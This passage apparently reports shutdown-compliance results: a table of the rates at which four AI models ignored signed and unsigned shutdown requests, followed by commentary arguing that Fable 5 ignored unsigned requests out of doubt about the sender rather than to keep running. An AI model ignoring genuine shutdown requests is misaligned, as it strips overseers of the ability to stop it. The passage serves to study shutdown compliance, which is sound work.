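| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When shutdown requests were unsigned, the models that most readily obeyed genuine ones also tended to be the easiest to stop with a fake one. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of those it could verify, which suggests that it ignored the unsigned ones mostly because it doubted who sent them, not because it was trying to keep running.
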